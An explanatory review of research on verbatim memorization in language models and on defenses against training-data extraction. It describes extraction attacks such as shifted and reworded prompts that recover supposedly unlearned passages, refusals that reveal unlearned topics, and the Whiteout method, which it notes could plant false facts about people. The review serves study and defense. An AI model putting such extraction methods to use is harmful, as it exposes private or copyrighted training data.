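A model that has memorized a passage still needs a trigger to recite it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the parts of a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model that start the recitation. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model completed perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model departed from the original text. This located the points where a single token determines whether the model recites or writes something new. They then searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that largely account for the model's behavior at those points.

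A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely determined whether the model started to recite memorized text, and a circuit of 14 connections determined whether it continued. Disrupting the first circuit also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to 12%. The second circuit worked poorly for starting a recitation. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger may draw on storage spread more widely through the model.

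This would fit the patching results, but a circuit that controls recitation doesn't have to contain the text. The circuits also performed poorly when the team disrupted them in cruder ways, such as setting activations to zero. The examples in the paper are mostly one-line biographies of athletes, which a model could largely guess.

### Does greater capability mean more leakage?

The experiments connect memorization to skill at predicting text. They don't establish that each more capable model will leak more than the last, because developers also change the data and the training procedure.

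*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Within families, larger models memorized more and generally needed less of the original prompt to recall the same passage. Ordinary prose also made up more of what they memorized, as one would expect if language skill helps models memorize.

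Between families, however, memorization rates differed by up to a factor of 100. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but had a lower rate at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. Nasr and colleagues extracted more distinct sequences from the 3-billion-parameter RedPajama model than from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The amount of data matters because a model's capacity is limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random tokens until they could store no more, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bit in their own setup, but both teams found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002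 bits per token if it trains on 15 trillion tokens. It can therefore memorize only a tiny part of its data, and duplication strongly affects which part.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough data, these models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so they attribute all successful extraction in that setting to generalization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen set can contain near-copies of training text, and that a negative result for one method doesn't carry over to others. Their OLMo comparison found a clear difference between training and unseen text at 50 tokens. Ordinary deduplication may also be too weak to have the same effect, since the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data yielded a slightly larger number of distinct sequences than the other Pythia models.

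Training settings can reverse the apparent effect of model size on memorization. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters seemed to memorize less than one with 70 million, but the larger model had trained at a tenth of the learning rate. When *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) held training conditions equal, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters memorized more than one with 1 billion.

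Google's model reports provide the clearest evidence that newer models do not always leak more. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models memorize far less than all their predecessors. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters memorize about the same amount, and the 1-billion-parameter version memorizes less. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar decline for Google's commercial models. *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes the decline across Gemma releases to changes in architecture and training. It also reports no memorization in a model trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one example can affect the weights.

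These reports measure how often a model completes passages sampled from across its training data, usually from a 50-token prompt. The average completion rate can be very low even if the model has memorized a few popular works almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reproduced more than three quarters of the first Harry Potter book in the 2025 extraction experiments. Counting only exact matches also misses a lot of memorized text, since Gemma 3 produced roughly 24 times as many approximate copies as exact ones.

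Most of the evidence about the internal mechanisms of memorization comes from relatively small models. The circuit study used a model with 125 million parameters, the patching between models used 160 million, and the work on forgetting stopped at 6.9 billion. Measurements of output from larger models disagree. Memorization keeps rising up to 32 billion parameters in OLMo 2 but is nearly flat from 4 to 27 billion in Gemma 3. Repeating the paired-training experiment on models of that size could show whether Gemma's training procedure weakens the link between skill and memorization or only keeps the memorization rate low on the passages Google samples, but nobody has done this yet.

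## Whether defenses remove stored text or only suppress it

To prevent extraction, a developer can filter the model's output, change how the model trains, or edit the finished weights. A defense counts as removing a passage only if the weights then hold no more of it than those of a model never trained on it. Otherwise the text may reappear under another prompt or after more training, as happened with book text that Llama's instruction tuning had suppressed.

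### Filters on the output

An output filter compares a model's output with a collection of protected text and blocks any match. It doesn't change the weights, so it can only suppress stored text, not remove it. It also blocks only what its makers define as a match. Ippolito and colleagues (2023), as cited by Huang and colleagues, found that preventing a model from generating exact copies does not stop it from generating variants of them. A broader definition of a match would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more ordinary quotations and stock phrases.

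### Limiting what a model stores

Deduplication and differential privacy also don't target the model's internal mechanisms, but they act before or during training, so they can limit what the weights store. Developers can use them without knowing where the model would store a given passage.

Deduplication rarely removes all the repeated text from the training data. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia models trained on deduplicated data and found that some of the passages the models had memorized still occurred in that data more than five times. Removing duplicates can also weaken some of a model's skills. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on web text plus a small number of simple short stories. Models that saw the stories repeatedly became better at predicting new stories than models that saw each one once.

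Differential privacy puts a precise limit on each training example's influence. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible models. A training procedure M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small and δ is tiny, training with the example leads to nearly the same range of models as training without it. This guarantee comes close to the definition of removal and holds against every attack, including future ones. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's effect on an update and adding random noise.

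The guarantee weakens with repetition. If a passage occurs in k examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one copy and 22,000 for ten, so a developer still needs to remove duplicates. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) list lower accuracy, limits on model size and high training costs as further drawbacks, and they think developers are unlikely to adopt the method for mainstream models. VaultGemma, the differentially private model in which Google found no memorization, is a small research model.

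### Unlearning under varied prompts

After training, a developer can try to make a model unlearn a passage by changing its weights. Gradient ascent reverses the training objective on the passage, which makes the passage less probable. Sparse finetuning changes only a few weights, and neuron pruning switches off neurons that seem to hold the passage.

Huang and colleagues tested all three methods with prompts not used for unlearning, because their patching experiments had suggested that models rebuild memorized text from shared components, which many prompts might activate. They took passages that a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model had memorized, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and unlearned the continuation. Then they tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some began later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it, while others replaced a word with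 a similar one.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse finetuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

*Average number of memorized tokens reproduced after unlearning, counting the best result among the varied prompts.*

For gradient ascent and sparse finetuning, the share of continuations that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the best of 1,000 attempts using varied prompts. The weights must therefore still have encoded these passages. Taking the best of 1,000 attempts favors the varied prompts, but an attacker can also make many attempts.

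Neuron pruning prevented extraction better, but the pruned models often answered the varied prompts with repetitive nonsense. This is poor evidence that the memorized text was removed, because a model that can no longer write normally can't recite the text even if it is still stored.

### Looking for traces inside the model

No set of prompts covers every possible attack, so Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorized text in the hidden states instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to distinguish memorized passages, such as software licences, from paraphrases of them. A probe trained on a single passage would only learn to recognize its words, so they used several and tested the probe on a passage and paraphrase it had not seen. If the probe can tell these apart, memorized passages may share some internal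 signature.

After five published unlearning methods, the probe still identified the memorized text perfectly. This is weak evidence because it comes from a tiny transformer, with 810,000 parameters, that had memorized only one injected sentence, so there was no second memorized sentence to test the probe on. Rupa and Andy call the probe "saturated by construction" in models with a single secret. One of the five methods, gradient ascent, had not even stopped the model from producing the sentence.

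They also ran four of the methods on Pythia-70M, using seven memorized passages and seven paraphrases. The probe scored 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 afterwards, or 12 to 13 correct answers out of 14. But 0.929 is also the 95th percentile of the probe's best scores across layers when the labels are shuffled at random, so these scores can't establish that a signal survived. Gradient ascent also severely damaged the model, raising its perplexity on other text, a standard measure of prediction error, from 191 to over 10,000.

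Another control used a Pythia-70M network with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything. Rupa and Andy measured how much better the probe separated memorized passages from paraphrases than it separated two sets of paraphrases from each other. The untrained network's average advantage was about three fifths of the trained model's, so much of the average signal comes from the architecture and the choice of texts. Training also adds something, since the signal peaked in the first layer of the untrained network but in a middle layer of the trained one. A larger test with 30 passages from Pythia's training data also gave a clear signal, at 96.5% accuracy, but it examined the original model, not an unlearned one.

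The most informative comparison used a small model with nine secrets. Rupa and Andy trained it to imitate a second model that had never learned any fixed secrets. The first model stopped reciting its secrets, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated. By the strict definition, removal was incomplete. But the remaining trace may reflect only which openings once had a fixed continuation, not what the continuation was. In Pythia-70M, deleting the direction in the hidden states that the probe relied on barely affected recitation, so the trace seems largely separate from the mechanism that produces the recited text.

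An auditor might also mistake a probe score of zero for complete erasure. Rupa and Andy developed a training method that makes memorized passages and their paraphrases look alike to the probe. On Pythia-70M, a newly fitted probe then got every answer wrong. Reversing its answers gives a perfect score, so the information that distinguishes the passages from their paraphrases was still there.

The study's relearning test is even harder to interpret. After edits to different parts of the small model, direct training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps. The unedited model took two steps by the same measure, so the step count barely distinguishes a model that has memorized the secret from one that hasn't. The test also lacked a control model that had never seen the secret. Any model can learn a short secret through direct training, so fast relearning is evidence of leftover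 information only if the control learns more slowly. A separate test included such a control, a model that started from random weights. When Rupa and Andy trained the edited model on background text without the secret, its probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3% for fifty steps, while the control's stayed below 1.6%, so that test gives no sign that the secret was about to return.

### Edits that nearly end exact recall

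Other experiments give more hope that editing the weights can work. Eichin and colleagues used their analysis of training updates to score how much each parameter had contributed to learning 64 memorized passages. They set the highest-scoring parameters to zero, excluding the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, zeroing 0.02% of the eligible parameters nearly ended exact recall, even with scores based only on the first 2,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or roughly 16,000 parameters, was enough. These smaller edits raised the loss (the prediction error) on other text by less than 0.1.

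Those 16,000 parameters could contain the passages, or they could be a switch that the model needs in order to recite anything. Their number doesn't settle the question, because at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, they could hold about 58,000 bits, more than enough to specify the 2,048 tokens in the test. Another experiment by Eichin and colleagues suggests a switch, because disabling a single attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 passages extractable, and one head is unlikely to hold dozens of unrelated passages. Disabling the head also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. The single-head edit worked in models with up to 1 billion parameters and failed in those with 1.4 billion or more.

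Exact recall is also easy to disrupt with edits that don't target memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for attention heads they could disable in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models without worsening performance on a language benchmark. Disabling these heads reduced the number of passages the models recited exactly by 44 to 94%. In GPT-2 XL, disabling 729 of the 1,200 heads reduced the count from 5,590 passages to 315 and slightly improved perplexity on the benchmark.

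Disabling the same number of heads at random cut GPT-2 XL's count further, to 140, but raised its perplexity from 10 to 147. Choosing the heads carefully therefore mainly protected the model's general ability, and disabling almost any large set of heads would have disrupted recitation. On memorized text, the gap between the model's top two token choices shrank by about half, and these losses of confidence add up over a passage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call the method mitigation rather than unlearning because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

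Both studies measured greedy decoding from the original openings, without varying the prompts or retraining the edited models. Gradient ascent had partly passed the same kind of test before Huang and colleagues changed the prompts.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction, to separate memorized text from widely used skills. For a single memorized passage, a few directions are sharply curved. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that support widely used skills stay curved. Deleting the flat directions should therefore remove recitation before it affects those skills.

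Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix W in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B into components. They computed a matrix A, which records how the inputs to W vary together, and a matrix G, which does the same for the gradients at its output. Each component pairs an eigenvector of G with an eigenvector of A, and the product of their eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ, estimates the component's curvature. They kept the most curved components until these made up 60% of the total estimated curvature and set the rest to zero.

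After the curvature edit, the model completed 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. It completed 16.1% of memorized historical quotations. A rival method that trains on a list of passages to forget did almost as well on similar passages, at 6.0%, but the model still completed 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit's advantage on the quotations is important because no developer can list everything a model has memorized. Choosing which layers to edit did require some memorized examples.

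| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

*Performance of OLMo-2 7B after the curvature edit.*

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones, and accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Entanglement predicts this kind of damage, since arithmetic and rare facts seem to depend on some of the same little-used directions as recitation.

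When Merullo and colleagues repeated the shifted-prompt test, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens out of 48, which is still far shorter than after gradient ascent. They did not test reworded prompts or retraining. They do not claim full removal, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

### Separating memorization during training

If standard training entangles memorized text with general skills, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tested how entangled they are. They trained one model on 100 short stories and another on stories with random tokens attached, both repeated 128 times. Then they tried to remove the memorized text by finding and switching off the neurons responsible. One of their two methods removed the random strings very effectively, but it was less successful with the natural stories and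 damaged the model more when removing them.

They also proved a theorem about a simplified linear network that can memorize an example by reusing the features that support its general skills or by using a separate set. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, and reusing features that are already strong takes less additional weight than building new ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, training therefore never reaches the fully separate solution. Few existing features are useful for memorizing a random string, which would explain why random strings are easier to remove. The theorem doesn't cover real transformers, but the experiments with stories are consistent with it.

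Ghosal and colleagues tested a training method in which repeated text updates only one group of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text updates only another, the general neurons. The general neurons learned less because the repeated text never updated them. Switching off the memorization neurons still harmed the model, and the harm grew as training went on. Both groups had been active together whenever the model made a prediction, so the general neurons had come to depend on the memorization neurons.

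Their own method, memorization sinks, lets all text update a shared set of neurons. Each document also activates the same few neurons from a reserved set every time it appears. Other documents rarely use those neurons, so information about the document stored there tends to survive. In the shared neurons, training on other text keeps overwriting that information, much as Eichin and colleagues observed in Pythia. The shared neurons don't come to depend on any reserved neuron, because each one is usually off. After training, the developer deletes the reserved set.

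In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data.

Closing half the gap between a model's loss on memorized and unseen text can stop recitation without removing the memorized text. Suppose the loss is 2 bits per token on unseen text and almost zero on memorized text. Closing half the gap raises the loss on memorized text to about 1 bit, or a typical probability of one half per token. Random sampling would then almost never produce 50 correct tokens in a row, but the model would still hold about half of the information specific to the passage. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested the method against extraction attacks. The method also depends on recognizing when a document recurs. It still worked when 10% of repetitions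 were labeled wrongly but worked much less well at 50%, which could be a problem for web text full of near-copies.

### Replacing personal facts

Whiteout, a method from Ha and colleagues, aims to stop a model from revealing personal facts such as someone's home address. It finetunes the model on about ten examples that pair the person with a false but plausible birthday, email address or home address, so that the true value becomes no more likely than a wrong one. They tested it on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and report that the protection withstood jailbreaks, relearning and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Whiteout breaks the link between a person and a fact, so its success doesn't carry over to long passages, such as those from a memorized novel. The same technique could plant false information about someone.

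A false answer may attract less attention than a refusal. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found that in every case, unusual refusals revealed whom or what a model had unlearned. They also revealed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. If a medical assistant refuses only when someone asks about a particular patient and HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the connection that the unlearning was supposed to hide.
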